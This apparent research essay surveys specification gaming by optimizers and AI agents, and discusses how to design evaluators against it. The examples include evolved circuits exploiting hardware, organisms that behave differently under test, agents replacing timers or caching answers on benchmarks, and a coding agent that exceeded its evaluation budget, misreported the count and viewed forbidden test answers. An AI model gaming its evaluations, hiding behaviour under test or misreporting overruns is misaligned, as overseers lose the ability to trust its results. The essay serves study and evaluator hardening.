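The circuit also depended on temperature. During evolution, the chip's surface had been at about 31°C, give or take 5 degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At both temperatures, the output for one of the tones was no longer steady.

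Thompson's measurements suggest a milder dependence on the hardware than Lehman and colleagues describe. In their short retelling, the circuit worked only in the laboratory's temperature conditions and exploited manufacturing peculiarities of one chip. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. This test doesn't establish how the circuit would perform on another chip, but it shows that the search could adapt to new silicon quickly.

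### Ten transistors and a radio signal

Paul Layzell built a board on which a computer could connect components in almost any pattern by setting electronic switches. Layzell used it to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a regular wave, from ten transistors and no capacitors, aiming for 25 kilohertz. Early trials rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation, and they failed because random networks of transistors almost never oscillate. Layzell then rewarded any output, even noise, to give the search a starting point.

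The resulting score had three parts, which rewarded a strong signal, an average frequency close to the target, and a steady frequency. With $a$ for the amplitude, $f$ for the average frequency, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ for the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and $k$ for a constant, Bird and Layzell give

$$\text{fitness} = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\right)$$

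when $f$ is above 60 hertz, and just $a$ otherwise. The 60-hertz cutoff was there because the mains supply in Britain hums at 50 hertz. So the experimenters had foreseen that a circuit might pick up a signal from its surroundings, and had guarded against the obvious one.

The evaluator took 20 measurements at intervals of 100 microseconds, a window of 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. A signal that wanders between 24 and 26 kilohertz during that window and averages 25 still earns 24/26, or 92%, of the largest possible frequency reward. The signal's behavior after the window does not affect the score.

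Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. But an oscilloscope showed that some high-scoring circuits had weak outputs of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory, which were apparently stable enough over 2 milliseconds to score well. The copper tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial. An open switch, with a resistance to incoming current of at least 100 million ohms, made the input extremely sensitive. In many of these circuits, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near.

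Other circuits depended on other equipment in the laboratory. In earlier experiments, some used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to zero volts, and stopped working when Layzell unplugged it. Some oscillators ran until somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. One of these worked again when the computer reloaded it, with the iron on or off, but failed if the computer set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suspect that it needed an electric charge left over from setting the switches in one particular order.

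In each case, the score measured a property of the output, and the search kept circuits whose output had that property. The soldering iron mattered because it was there during the tests, and the evaluator could not distinguish a circuit that oscillated unaided from one that needed the iron.

### Crashed opponents, deleted files and playing dead

Programs can exploit other programs in the same way. In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen taught an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin that ended with a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board. Lehman and colleagues recount that one entry was an evolved neural network whose outputs passed through an exponential function to give the coordinates of its move. This let it choose from a huge range of squares, since an output of 3 becomes about 20 and an output of 9.2 becomes about 10,000.

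The search found that an extremely distant opening move won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. If a program used one byte per square, a board of 10,000 by 10,000 squares would take 100 megabytes, more memory than most desktop computers had at the time.

The rules of five-in-a-row describe squares and stones but not memory. A planner that looked ahead using only those rules would rate the distant move as a wasted turn. The evolutionary search favoured the move because it won games against those particular programs. This case is closer than the circuits to the situation of a domain-restricted optimizer, because the game was purely abstract and the exploit still used a computer's memory.

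The deleted target files are weaker evidence about selection. When a GenProg candidate deleted the files of correct answers, the other candidates then got perfect scores too, so it gained no advantage over them. In the memory calculation, this would be like giving both groups of designs an average of 1, which leaves their shares unchanged. The deletion probably began as a chance mutation, and it counted as a success because of how the test handled missing files. It could still make the search fail, because the search might return any of the broken programs as a finished repair.

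The deletion also broke an assumption in Demski's picture of selection, that an option's quality does not depend on what the search tried earlier. Once one candidate can change another's score, each test is partly an action that alters the conditions for later tests, which is a feature of control.

Lehman and colleagues cite *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010) for the deletion. That paper does not describe it, though all three researchers also contributed to the collection. It does explain how such a deletion could happen. Schulte and colleagues repaired programs by copying, deleting and swapping their low-level instructions without safety checks, so a candidate program might do almost anything when it ran. Some ignored the operating system's usual signals to stop. To protect the host, the researchers ran the tests in a virtual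 machine, a software imitation of a separate computer. If the deletion happened in that set-up, it probably destroyed only files inside the virtual machine.

Charles Ofria wanted to prevent small self-copying programs, called digital organisms, from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise despite this test.

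The test environment had been giving every mutant the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs and to copy quickly otherwise. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator. Ofria then changed the test to use the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped but did not solve the problem, because some organisms now performed the tasks that speed up copying only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and the survivors could later copy faster.

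Measuring a mutant ten times would cut that chance to about 1 in 1,000, if the results were independent, but would take ten times as long. Ofria instead tracked copying rates along each line of descent during normal operation, and removed any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This worked because the organisms were no longer measured in a separate test, where they could behave differently.

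The organisms had no representation of Ofria or the purpose of the test. Only the mutants that responded to the fixed inputs by stopping survived.

### What the exploits used

The cases differ in how close they came to the computer that ran the search.

| Case | What helped the candidate | What the candidate reached |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's tone circuit | Interactions between unconnected cells | The device under test |
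| Bird and Layzell's radio | Signals from nearby PCs | The device under test and its surroundings, possibly including emissions from the computer running the search |
| Five-in-a-row player | Opponents ran out of memory | An opponent's program |
| GenProg candidate | The correct answers were missing | The evaluator's files |
| Ofria's organisms | The test inputs never changed | The evaluator's verdict, but no files or hardware |

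Thompson's search ran on a PC and tested circuits on a separate chip, which sat on a card plugged into that PC. Thompson reports no sign that the circuit affected the PC or relied on it. The experiment therefore doesn't show an optimizer exploiting the computer it runs on, and it supports claims about that computer only by analogy.

The memory calculation is analogous to Thompson's experiment in one respect. In both, a score that depends on an unmodelled physical property can select for that property, whether it belongs to a chip on test or to the host.

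The two searches differ greatly in what a candidate can change. Thompson's 1,800 bits rewired physical gates. A logic gate is a group of transistors, and digital designers follow strict rules to keep each gate clearly on or off. Thompson's search was free of those rules and used whatever the gates did when connected in unusual ways. The amplifier search can't rewire its own processor, so the designers' rules still apply there, and its 20 numbers can change little about the host except how long it works, how much memory it uses and how warm it gets. This protection comes from the processor's designers and the search's narrow output, not from the missing variable in the world model.

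The radio comes closer to involving the host computer, which ran the search. The host was connected to Layzell's board, so it may have been one of the transmitters, but Bird and Layzell mention only nearby PCs. Even if the host was a transmitter, the circuits would have received its signals without changing anything on it.

### Would a simulator have prevented the radio?

Dharna and colleagues conclude from the radio and similar cases that "optimization pressure does not respect the nominal boundaries of a task". They make the stronger claim that a system will go outside its intended sandbox if it can reach its goal that way.

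That prediction is too strong for selection. Half of Layzell's runs produced the intended oscillators. Selection also needs a path of small gains or a lucky jump. Thompson's earlier experiments scored only whether the output was above or below a single threshold, and they failed because slight improvements did not raise the score. Layzell's first trials failed for a similar reason. If an exploit requires ten coordinated changes that help only together, selection will find it just as hard to reach as an intended solution with the same requirement. A planner could work out all ten changes in advance, but only if its model covers the relevant hardware.

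But Dharna and colleagues also say that the radio was possible only because evolution took place in a physical medium and not in a simplified simulation. Bird and Layzell argue more fully that someone who writes a simulation has to specify how each outside influence changes each sensor, and leaves out whatever seems irrelevant to keep the calculation from taking too long. This fixes the possible connections between a circuit and its surroundings in advance, and no amount of searching can add one.

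Their own simulations support this. When they simulated the evolved oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits, the oscillators failed to oscillate. One circuit depended on the oscilloscope, and its simulation worked when they represented the oscilloscope as a simple resistance. Experimenters can thus add an outside influence to a simulation once they know about it, but a search within the simulation can't discover it.

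This argument is correct for the simulated amplifier. No choice of 20 component values can make a simulated transistor pick up a radio signal, because the equations contain no radio waves. An engineer can rule out circuits like Layzell's by scoring candidates only in simulation.

But each simulation is also a program run that takes time and memory. If the evaluator meets the independence condition, and so returns the same score on every host, a candidate's effects on the host can't raise its own score or another candidate's. Selection then can't act on those effects, and the share of low-memory designs stays at 50%. The set of hosts must include damaged ones, such as a host with missing answer files, where GenProg's evaluator returned a different score.

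The five-in-a-row player's exploit would have failed if the tournament had given each program unlimited memory or restricted moves to squares near existing stones.

### Planning in a model that real runs keep correcting

Many optimizers combine planning with selection. They choose candidates by a model's predictions, try them, and retrain the model on the results. Demski mentions algorithms of this type, which model how scores vary across the options. At any moment, such an optimizer ranks candidates only by its model's predictions, so it satisfies the premise that seemed to rule out choosing a candidate for its effect on the host. But those predictions are based partly on the results of earlier runs.

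Suppose the amplifier search plans with a statistical model that the engineer refits every night to that day's scores. On a busy Monday, half the designs with large capacitors time out. By Tuesday the model underrates these designs, so the planner picks others.

Timeouts then become rare, so the search looks healthy in Tuesday's log. The model may remain wrong even if the host stays idle for the rest of the week, because the planner no longer tries the designs that would correct it. A search that deliberately tests uncertain options would return to large capacitors sooner and could discover that they are fine. If the host were still busy, these tests would add more timeouts to the records.

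Choosing between models can introduce a subtler influence. Say the engineer compares two, neither of which has a variable for running time. Model A predicts gain and power accurately, and its chosen amplifiers are worth 0.95 on average, but a fifth of them time out. Model B overrates a family of circuits that happens to be quick to simulate. Its choices are worth only 0.85, but they always finish. The average scores are

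$$\text{A: } 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.76, \qquad \text{B: } 1 \times 0.85 = 0.85.$$

An engineer who keeps the model with the better results will keep B. Its mistakes about amplifiers help the search avoid timeouts, although nothing in B is recognizably about a computer. If the engineer repeats the comparison every week with slightly altered copies of the winner, selection on real runs will act on the models as it acted on the amplifiers. The engineer could detect this by checking each model's predictions of gain against measurements, but not by checking its list of variables.

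The engineer could avoid both problems by retraining only on the gain and power from completed simulations, and by comparing the models' predictions on a fixed set of amplifiers chosen in advance. Model A would win that comparison. The set should include slow circuits, with their simulations run to the end, because a set of only quick circuits would hide B's worst errors.

When no simulator is accurate enough, candidates have to be tested on physical hardware. For these cases, Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring it on its performance across all those conditions. A circuit that relied on a quirk of one chip would do badly on the others. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. Thompson hoped that evolution would find general solutions but warned that it might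 not, since no set of test conditions can include every combination. A circuit could still improve its score by relying on a quirk that all the chips shared.

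## When running time is part of the score

Testing a circuit on ten chips makes sense because nobody wants an amplifier that works on only one of them. But an engineer who needs results by five o'clock has a good reason to prefer whatever runs fastest on the office computer, and a score that rewards that speed has to depend on that computer.

As before, $S(x)$ is the quality of candidate $x$ and $T(x,h)$ is its running time on a host in state $h$. A simple score that rewards speed is

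$$\text{score}(x,h) = S(x) - \lambda\,T(x,h),$$

where $\lambda$ is how much quality the engineer would give up to save one second. If $\lambda$ is above zero, this score fails the independence condition on any set of hosts that run at different speeds. The world model can still contain nothing but voltages and currents.

### Two search methods and two processors

Suppose the engineer wants to improve the search code itself. An outer search generates variants of the code, gives each one an hour of wall-clock time on the amplifier problem, and keeps the variants that most often find a design meeting both targets. Georgiev and colleagues evolved search programs in a similar way, giving each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds.

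Say two variants are left. The table method keeps partial solutions from earlier simulations in a 25-megabyte table and reuses them. The recomputing method starts every simulation from scratch. The office computer's 30-megabyte cache holds the whole table. The engineer's laptop has a 20-megabyte cache, so the processor must keep fetching parts of the table from main memory, which is much slower. For simplicity, assume every candidate has a 1% chance of meeting the targets, whichever method picks it. The timings below are invented.

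| Method | Computer | Seconds per candidate | Candidates in an hour | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Office | 12 | 300 | 95% |
| Recomputing | Office | 24 | 150 | 78% |
| Table | Laptop | 48 | 75 | 53% |
| Recomputing | Laptop | 24 | 150 | 78% |

The outer search would keep the table method on the office computer and the recomputing method on the laptop. Neither method contains a number for the cache size, and the circuit simulator's equations are the same throughout. The restriction to voltages and currents never applied to the outer search, which compares programs using a score that depends on running time.

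If the engineer allowed each method 150 candidates instead of an hour, both would succeed 78% of the time on both computers. This limit would remove the host's effect on the comparison but also hide the speed difference the engineer cares about.

### A reversal between real solvers

*Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter, 2017) reports a similar reversal in programs that search for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The experiments used SMAC, an optimizer that tries different settings for a program, measures how it performs, and fits a statistical model to the results. The score, where lower was better, was the average processor time in seconds, with any run that passed the cutoff counted as ten times the cutoff.

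On a cloud machine with a 30-megabyte cache, the solver Minisat-HACK-999ED scored 187 and Clasp scored 215. On a university cluster with 20-megabyte caches, Minisat-HACK-999ED scored 205 and Clasp scored 193. SMAC tuned each solver separately on each system, and the scores come from the best of 12 tuning runs.

Eggensperger and colleagues warn that the best of 12 runs is a noisy measure, and they could not afford to repeat the cloud experiment. As a check, they ran the cloud-tuned settings on the cluster, where Minisat-HACK-999ED did worse than both Clasp and a third solver. That makes the reversal more convincing, but it doesn't prove that the cache caused it, because the two systems also had different processor generations and clock speeds.

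Another of their examples does isolate a memory effect. During SMAC's early development, they gave a solver the full path to its problem file in one set-up and a shorter, relative path in the other. Running times differed by up to 20%, although the solver took the same number of search steps. The solver kept the text of its command in memory, so a longer file name shifted other data and changed how often the processor missed its cache. An optimizer that could choose file names and was rewarded for speed might well have chosen them by length.

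### Obeying a budget or reasoning about it

An optimizer can stay within a compute budget without estimating time. The amplifier search picks its next 20 values the same way whether it has a minute left or an hour. Other software stops it when the time is up, so the budget still affects which designs it finds.

*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) opens with a chess player in a tournament deciding whether to think longer about the current move or save time for later. A player who is short of time may ignore a complicated-looking move because she doubts she could think it through. The clock then affects which move she plays, although the rules for moving the pieces don't involve a clock.

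Rational metareasoning makes this kind of decision systematic. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) takes its central quantity, the value of computation, from work by Russell and Wefald in 1991. It is the expected benefit of a computation minus its cost, usually in time or energy. If $b$ stands for the optimizer's current beliefs, $b'$ for its beliefs after computation $c$, and $U(a \mid b)$ for the expected worth of action $a$ given those beliefs, then

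$$\text{VOC}(c,b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\!\left[\max_a U(a \mid b')\right] - \max_a U(a \mid b) - \text{cost}(c).$$

Suppose the best amplifier so far scores 0.85, and one more simulation has a 20% chance of finding one that scores 0.95, so its expected benefit is 0.02. If each second of computing lowers the score by 0.001 and the simulation takes 12 seconds, the value of computation is 0.008 and the search should continue. If the host is busy and the simulation would take 24 seconds, the value falls to −0.004 and the search should stop.

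To make this decision, the optimizer needs an estimate of how long its simulation will take on its host. *A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search* (2015) describes metareasoning as combining a model of the problem with "a model of the computations". For the amplifier, the model of the problem covers circuits, and the model of the computations covers the search's own work. A developer who measures that work in seconds gives the optimizer a variable for the speed of the host, which the restricted model left out.

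That variable can be a single number, seconds per simulation, which contains no information about networks, files or how a processor works. The developer can avoid even this by counting steps instead of seconds. For a game-playing program, a step can be one position examined, and the number of positions doesn't depend on the machine's speed. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989), a program for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions, with both programs using the same evaluation function.

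*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* points out that choosing what to compute can itself take an extremely large amount of computation, and gives iterative deepening as a simple alternative that game programs use. The program looks one move ahead, then two, then three, and plays the best move it has found when time runs out, so it can meet a deadline without predicting how fast its computer will be.

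### A game about tensors with a stopwatch

Speed can also be the goal itself. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) pursued it with a model that describes only mathematics. Their system, AlphaTensor, plays a single-player game to find ways to multiply matrices. Each state of the game is a tensor, here a three-dimensional block of numbers. Each move subtracts a simple pattern from the block, and the aim is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. Each move corresponds to one multiplication in the finished algorithm and carries a penalty of one point.

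To find algorithms that are fast in practice, Fawzi and colleagues added a reward for speed at the end of the game. If $r_t$ is the ordinary reward at step $t$, the new one is

$$r'_t = r_t + \lambda b_t,$$

where $b_t$ is zero until the system has found a correct algorithm, and then equals minus the algorithm's measured running time. They timed the algorithms on two chips, an Nvidia V100 graphics processor and a Google TPU v2, using matrices with 8,192 rows and columns. The rest of the game stayed the same.

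The resulting algorithms ran faster than Strassen's well-known fast method applied at two levels. Fawzi and colleagues say AlphaTensor did this with "zero prior hardware knowledge". Algorithms tailored to one chip did less well on the other, so the search had adapted to each chip even though its states describe only blocks of numbers.

It had also adapted to the compiler, the software that translates an algorithm into instructions for the chip. The new algorithms needed more additions than Strassen's method but ran faster because the compiler could merge their operations efficiently.

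AlphaTensor plans with a neural network that estimates the total future reward from each state. When that reward includes running time, estimating it well requires predicting which sequences of moves lead to fast code on the chosen chip. The network's hidden numbers may then carry information about the chip, much as the network trained on amplifier timeouts could learn which circuits simulate slowly. If so, AlphaTensor could choose moves for their effect on running time while still planning only over tensors.

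AlphaTensor could do very little with such information. It output lists of small whole numbers, and separate software turned these into code and timed it. AlphaTensor could therefore tune an algorithm but not interfere with the timer. Fawzi and colleagues say they trained the network on TPU v3 chips and played the games on TPU v4 chips, so the search apparently ran on different chips from the ones being timed.

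### Fast because the work isn't done

Eggensperger and colleagues warn that an optimizer that minimizes only running time will typically find settings that make the program crash quickly. In 2012 they tuned a solver called Glucose and quickly found settings that seemed to set a new record on a collection of industrial problems. When they checked with Glucose's developers, they learned that the settings triggered a bug that made the solver report some solvable formulas as unsolvable.

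They later reconstructed the episode with 12 runs of SMAC. SMAC took between 300 and 3,000 seconds to find settings that looked better but sometimes gave wrong answers. On hard problems, a bug that produces a wrong answer often saves the time needed to find the right one. SMAC needed no information about the bug, because it only had to keep the settings with the shortest running times.

A limit on processor time can fail in a similar way. The scoring function set such a limit in one project with GenProg, a system that repairs programs by evolution. Lehman and colleagues recount that GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which never reached the limit because a sleeping program does no computing. GenProg changes programs by random mutation, without any model of how the operating system counts processor time.

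Eggensperger and colleagues recommend processor time over wall-clock time because other programs on the machine affect it less. The sleeping programs show that an evaluator also needs a wall-clock cutoff.

Language models can find more elaborate shortcuts. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, set AI agents 235 problems in speeding up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic of AI models on graphics processors. Lin and colleagues, who are at the chip maker NVIDIA, compare a kernel's running time $T_k$ with two others: $T_b$, the time of an already optimized version, and $T_{\text{SOL}}$, an estimate of the shortest time the chip could possibly take. The score is

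$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{T_k - T_{\text{SOL}}}{T_b - T_{\text{SOL}}}}.$$

If the shortest time the hardware allows is 50 microseconds and the optimized version takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67. Matching the optimized version scores 0.5, and reaching the hardware limit scores 1.

Lin and colleagues used agents to produce the optimized versions, and flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions for cheating. They sort the exploits into three families. Concurrency exploits moved work to a place the timer didn't cover. State caching relied on the evaluator running each kernel many times. The program did the calculation once, during the correctness check, and returned the stored answer during the timed runs. Environment manipulation included replacing the timing functions and doing the arithmetic at lower precision than the problem required.

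Most of these exploits used the evaluator's software more than the chip. A stored answer is quick to return on almost any computer. Lower precision is closer to a hardware effect, because graphics processors calculate faster with shorter numbers. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision when the result stays within tight tolerances.

*INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) gives agents a wider task. Each agent gets a language model, one H100 graphics processor and two hours to set up a server that runs the model as fast as possible. The model must keep at least 95% of its original accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions, a rule meant to stop agents from wrecking it for speed.

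One server's recorded speed was 118 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, and its separately measured time per token was 6.4 nanoseconds. An H100 needs about 4 milliseconds just to read a model of this size from its memory at the usual 16-bit precision, so the recorded time is not credible. The agent had subverted the measurement. Yet the server passed the accuracy test with 122 correct answers out of 500. The pass mark was 121.6, and the original model got 128. Random guessing among the ten options would have given about 50, so the server was probably still using a real model to answer.

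As a second check, an AI judge inspected each run for forbidden behaviour, and this removed the run above and ten others out of 180. People audited 50 runs and found no false accusations and one violation that the judge had missed. Longer time budgets didn't help the agents much. For two of the three models tested, the average speed-up rose between one and two hours, then fell slightly at four and eight. *INFERENCEBENCH* attributes part of the decline to more failed or invalid servers at the end of long runs, including some flagged for cheating.

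### A limit in the prompt and a limit in the software

An agent that can reason about its budget can also find arguments for exceeding it. In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) asked a coding agent to improve a second agent that answers science questions. The instructions allowed eight evaluations on the training questions, but no software enforced the limit. The coding agent ran ten, including one repeat, but counted nine. It then argued that the total was within the limit if it counted the repeated version as "shared". It also looked at test questions and their answers, which the instructions forbade.

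This was a single run, so it can't show how often agents break such limits. A separate AI judge flagged six messages about the budget, but all six concern the same overrun.

VeRO, Ursekar and colleagues' system, enforces the limit in software. The agent has to request each evaluation through a tool that counts the requests and blocks any beyond the budget, whatever reason the agent gives.

Counting evaluations does not measure the other resources an agent uses. Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge that two agents with the same number of evaluations may differ greatly in how much text they process or how much they cost. In one of their case studies, two runs were each allowed 178 samples. One used all 178 in just under seven hours, while the other used 129 and took more than twelve and a half hours.

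Enforcement also has to work. Eggensperger and colleagues tested a faulty evaluator that reported a timeout when a solver reached its limit but left the solver running. In 80 searches on five machines, the abandoned solvers piled up, slowing the machines and distorting the timings of later candidates. Only one machine finished on schedule after two days. A day later, three were still frozen and nobody could reach the fifth, though nothing in the searches had selected for disabling their hosts.

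### Restricted tasks and restricted models

The agents in SOL-ExecBench, InferenceBench and VeRO were language models that had learned about timers, memory and operating systems from text. Their developers told them what to produce and what not to do, but didn't limit what the models could describe. These experiments are good evidence that a narrow assignment doesn't keep an optimizer with broad knowledge from targeting its own evaluation, but not that an optimizer that models only voltages and currents would find the same tricks.

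Work on graphics processors has a further complication, because a domain-restricted model for designing fast kernels would have to cover the hardware itself, including memory, caches and clock speeds. Its developers could perhaps leave out the evaluator's timing code, but the model would still have to describe the kind of machine that runs that code.

AlphaTensor, SMAC and GenProg are more informative about optimizers without general knowledge. AlphaTensor adapted to particular chips, SMAC found settings that triggered a solver's bug, and GenProg produced a program that stayed under a limit on processor time by sleeping. None of them is known to have replaced a timing function. For AlphaTensor and SMAC, this may be due more to what they could output than to their models, since neither could submit a program of its own. GenProg could, and it also produced the program that deleted the files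 of correct answers.

InferenceBench compared its agents directly with SMAC, which also had two hours to speed up the same model but could change only the documented settings of a standard server program. SMAC reached an average speed-up of 11.53 over a basic set-up, while the best agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 8.08. Part of the difference came from agents that ended with a broken or invalid server, which counted as no speed-up. Newer models may well match SMAC. But in this comparison, SMAC achieved a larger speed-up than the agents even though it could only choose settings, and that restriction left it no way to write a server that faked its measurements.

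### Better timers, counted operations and second machines

Developers can make a speed test's timer harder to fool. Lin and colleagues fix the chip's clock speed, empty its cache before every timed run, and supply fresh copies of the inputs. Their evaluator runs each submission in a separate process and checks that nobody has replaced the timing functions. A language model checks the code for suspicious patterns, and people review any kernel before it becomes a new baseline.

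Lin and colleagues ban one way of running operations in parallel because agents can use it to hide work, though programmers also use it legitimately. They expect new exploits to appear, so they keep the human review. The score still depends on the host computer, even when the timer is accurate. On the office computer, for example, the table method does need only 12 seconds per candidate.

The estimate of the shortest possible time offers another check. Lin and colleagues inspect any kernel that appears to beat it, since either the estimate or the measurement must be wrong. This check would catch a claim of 6.4 nanoseconds per token but would miss a more modest fake. In the example with limits of 50 and 100 microseconds, a kernel that takes 100 but reports 60 would score 0.83 instead of 0.5 without going below the lower limit.

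Counting operations instead of seconds removes the clock, and Eggensperger and colleagues suggest it for very short runs, where timers are imprecise. They add that the count has to track running time, which it doesn't always do. The solver took the same number of steps with both versions of its file path, but its running times differed by up to 20%. AlphaTensor's algorithms needed more additions than Strassen's method and still finished sooner, so a search that minimized additions would have rejected some of the fastest algorithms.

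Rerunning the winners on another machine shows how much their results depend on the first. Eggensperger and colleagues recommend testing several settings on both the machine used for tuning and the one intended for actual use. In the invented example, a single trial on the laptop would expose the table method's weakness, but which method to keep would still depend on where the engineer plans to use it. Rerunning is also a poor test for cheating if the second machine runs the same evaluator, since a program that returns stored answers will look fast there too.

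The engineer could also run the outer search on the office computer and time each method on the laptop. Methods that suit the laptop would then score higher, much as circuits that suited a separate chip did in Thompson's search, and the office computer's cache would no longer affect the ranking. If the two machines had the same type of processor, though, methods adapted to the laptop would also suit the office computer.

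## From a trace of the hardware to a plan that uses it

A search method that suits the laptop's cache survived because the methods that didn't suit it were slower. No part of the search estimated the size of the cache or planned around it. An optimizer that did so would be using its host deliberately, and that takes four conditions:

1. The data that reach the optimizer carry a trace of the host, as scores do under a wall-clock limit.
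2. The learner can form a hypothesis about what causes the trace.
3. Some output available to the optimizer affects that cause.
4. The objective rewards the effect.

Suppose the evaluator simulates eight amplifiers at once and the optimizer picks all eight, aiming for the highest total score. Each design that is heavy to simulate slows the others by 5%. A candidate that would score 0.85 after 50 seconds on its own still finishes alongside four heavy designs, in 60 seconds, but times out with a fifth. A model that counts the heavy designs in each batch can fit this pattern from the log of past batches. Since the optimizer gains 0.85 by keeping the candidate from timing out, its best plan is to spread the heavy designs over several batches.

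An engineer might program an optimizer to use its host deliberately, so such use isn't necessarily harmful. But restricting the model to circuits was supposed to rule it out.

An optimizer that meets the other three conditions but has no hypothesis can still select candidates by their results on real runs, which is how the radio circuits arose. A hypothesis lets the optimizer work out an exploit before any candidate has found it by chance.

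### Four systems with the same task

The four conditions come apart when different kinds of optimizer work on the amplifier.

| System | Trace in the data | Hypothesis about the cause | Output that affects the cause | Reward for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed simulator with gradient search | Only with a wall-clock limit | No | Slightly, through running time and memory | Only with a wall-clock limit |
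| Learned simulator with memory of past runs | Yes, through timeouts | A rough one, about load | Yes, through running time and memory | Yes, if it plans several runs ahead |
| Sequence predictor trained only on circuit data | Depends on the files | Possible in principle | Only if something acts on its predictions | Not while it trains on fixed records |
| Language model given circuit tasks | Usually, on top of what it learned from text | Yes | Depends on its tools | Depends on the score |

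Gradient search calculates how the score would change if each component value changed slightly, then moves all 20 values in the direction of improvement:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \eta\,\nabla S(x),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the move. The gradient of $S$ doesn't reflect the time limit, so a design that takes 59 seconds gets the same treatment as one that takes 5. If a move leads to a timeout, a simple program might halve $\eta$ and try again, whether the circuit was hard to solve or the computer was busy. A busy afternoon can therefore leave its mark on the search, in the form of smaller moves. But the search stores only the 20 values and $\eta$, and no part of the program treats them as evidence about anything. The second condition fails, and an engineer can confirm this by reading the code.

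The learned simulator is a neural network that takes the 20 values and the most recent results, and predicts the next score. Take the borderline design that times out with probability 0.9 on a busy host and 0.1 on an idle one. Without memory, the best prediction is a 50% chance of a timeout. If the design has just timed out and the load hasn't changed, the host is busy with probability 0.9, and the chance of another timeout is

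$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

Using the previous result reduces the average squared error from 0.25 to about 0.15, so training pushes the network to compute a hidden number that rises after timeouts and falls after successes. That number acts as a variable for load, although the network has no concept of a computer.

Whether the objective rewards an effect on load depends on how far ahead the optimizer plans. Suppose a heavy simulation leaves the processor so hot that it runs slowly for the next minute. If the optimizer starts with a heavy design worth 0.95, its next candidate, worth 0.85, will time out and score 0. If it starts with a light design worth 0.80, that candidate will finish. A planner that considers only the next score picks the heavy design and ends up with a total of 0.95, while one that adds up two scores picks the light design and gets 1.65.

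So all four conditions can hold for a system that has only ever received component values and scores. But the plans it can make are limited. With only a number for load, for example, it can plan to keep the machine free, but not to delete files or get onto a network.

The sequence predictor is a larger network of the type used in language models. It trains from scratch on netlists and simulation results to predict the next symbol in a file. It can represent far more than a number for load. Its data might include netlists of adders and memory cells, so it could learn how parts of a processor work. Real circuit files may also contain comments, dates and file paths, so a dataset of "only circuit data" can include a good deal about the people and computers that produced it. However, training rewards the predictor for matching existing records, which its outputs can't change during training, so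 it gains nothing from affecting the host. This protection can end when an engineer uses its predictions to run the search.

A language model hardly needs the trace. It can guess from a table of scores with one unexplained zero that a simulation ran out of time, because its training text describes simulators that do so. An engineer therefore can't rely on the model failing to form the hypothesis, and has to work on the last two conditions by limiting what the model can output and using a score that host effects can't raise.

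### How much a thin stream of data can reveal

The sequence predictor is the hardest of the four to judge, because its data are narrow but it can represent a great deal. People who expect such a system to work out what lies beyond its data often cite Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008).

In the story, stars start to change brightness, one every second or so, in a pattern aimed at Earth. The people on this Earth have an average IQ of 140. Over a month and a half they receive 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte, which seem to form a picture. Ten years later a second picture arrives, and small differences between the two let physicists start working out the laws of motion of another universe. They become fairly sure that a computer in that universe is simulating their own. Eventually they deceive the beings who run the simulation, get access to those beings' internet and build machines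 in their world. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

A computational physicist disputes this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). A few frames would probably reveal that objects exist, that space has three dimensions and that the apple accelerates, but they would not reveal that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. A webcam would show both apples falling in the same direction, not toward each other. The frames would also fit many other explanations, such as a camera on an accelerating spaceship. Further frames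 would add little, because each mostly repeats the last.

The physicist had also tricked readers by using computer-generated pictures of an apple and some grass, made with code that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. No amount of intelligence could extract a law from pictures that don't depend on it. One reader objected that a superintelligence would judge theories by how simply it can state them, not by how little computation it takes to simulate them, and that relativity might then do well. That could affect which theory a reasoner guesses first, but the pictures would still contain no evidence for it.

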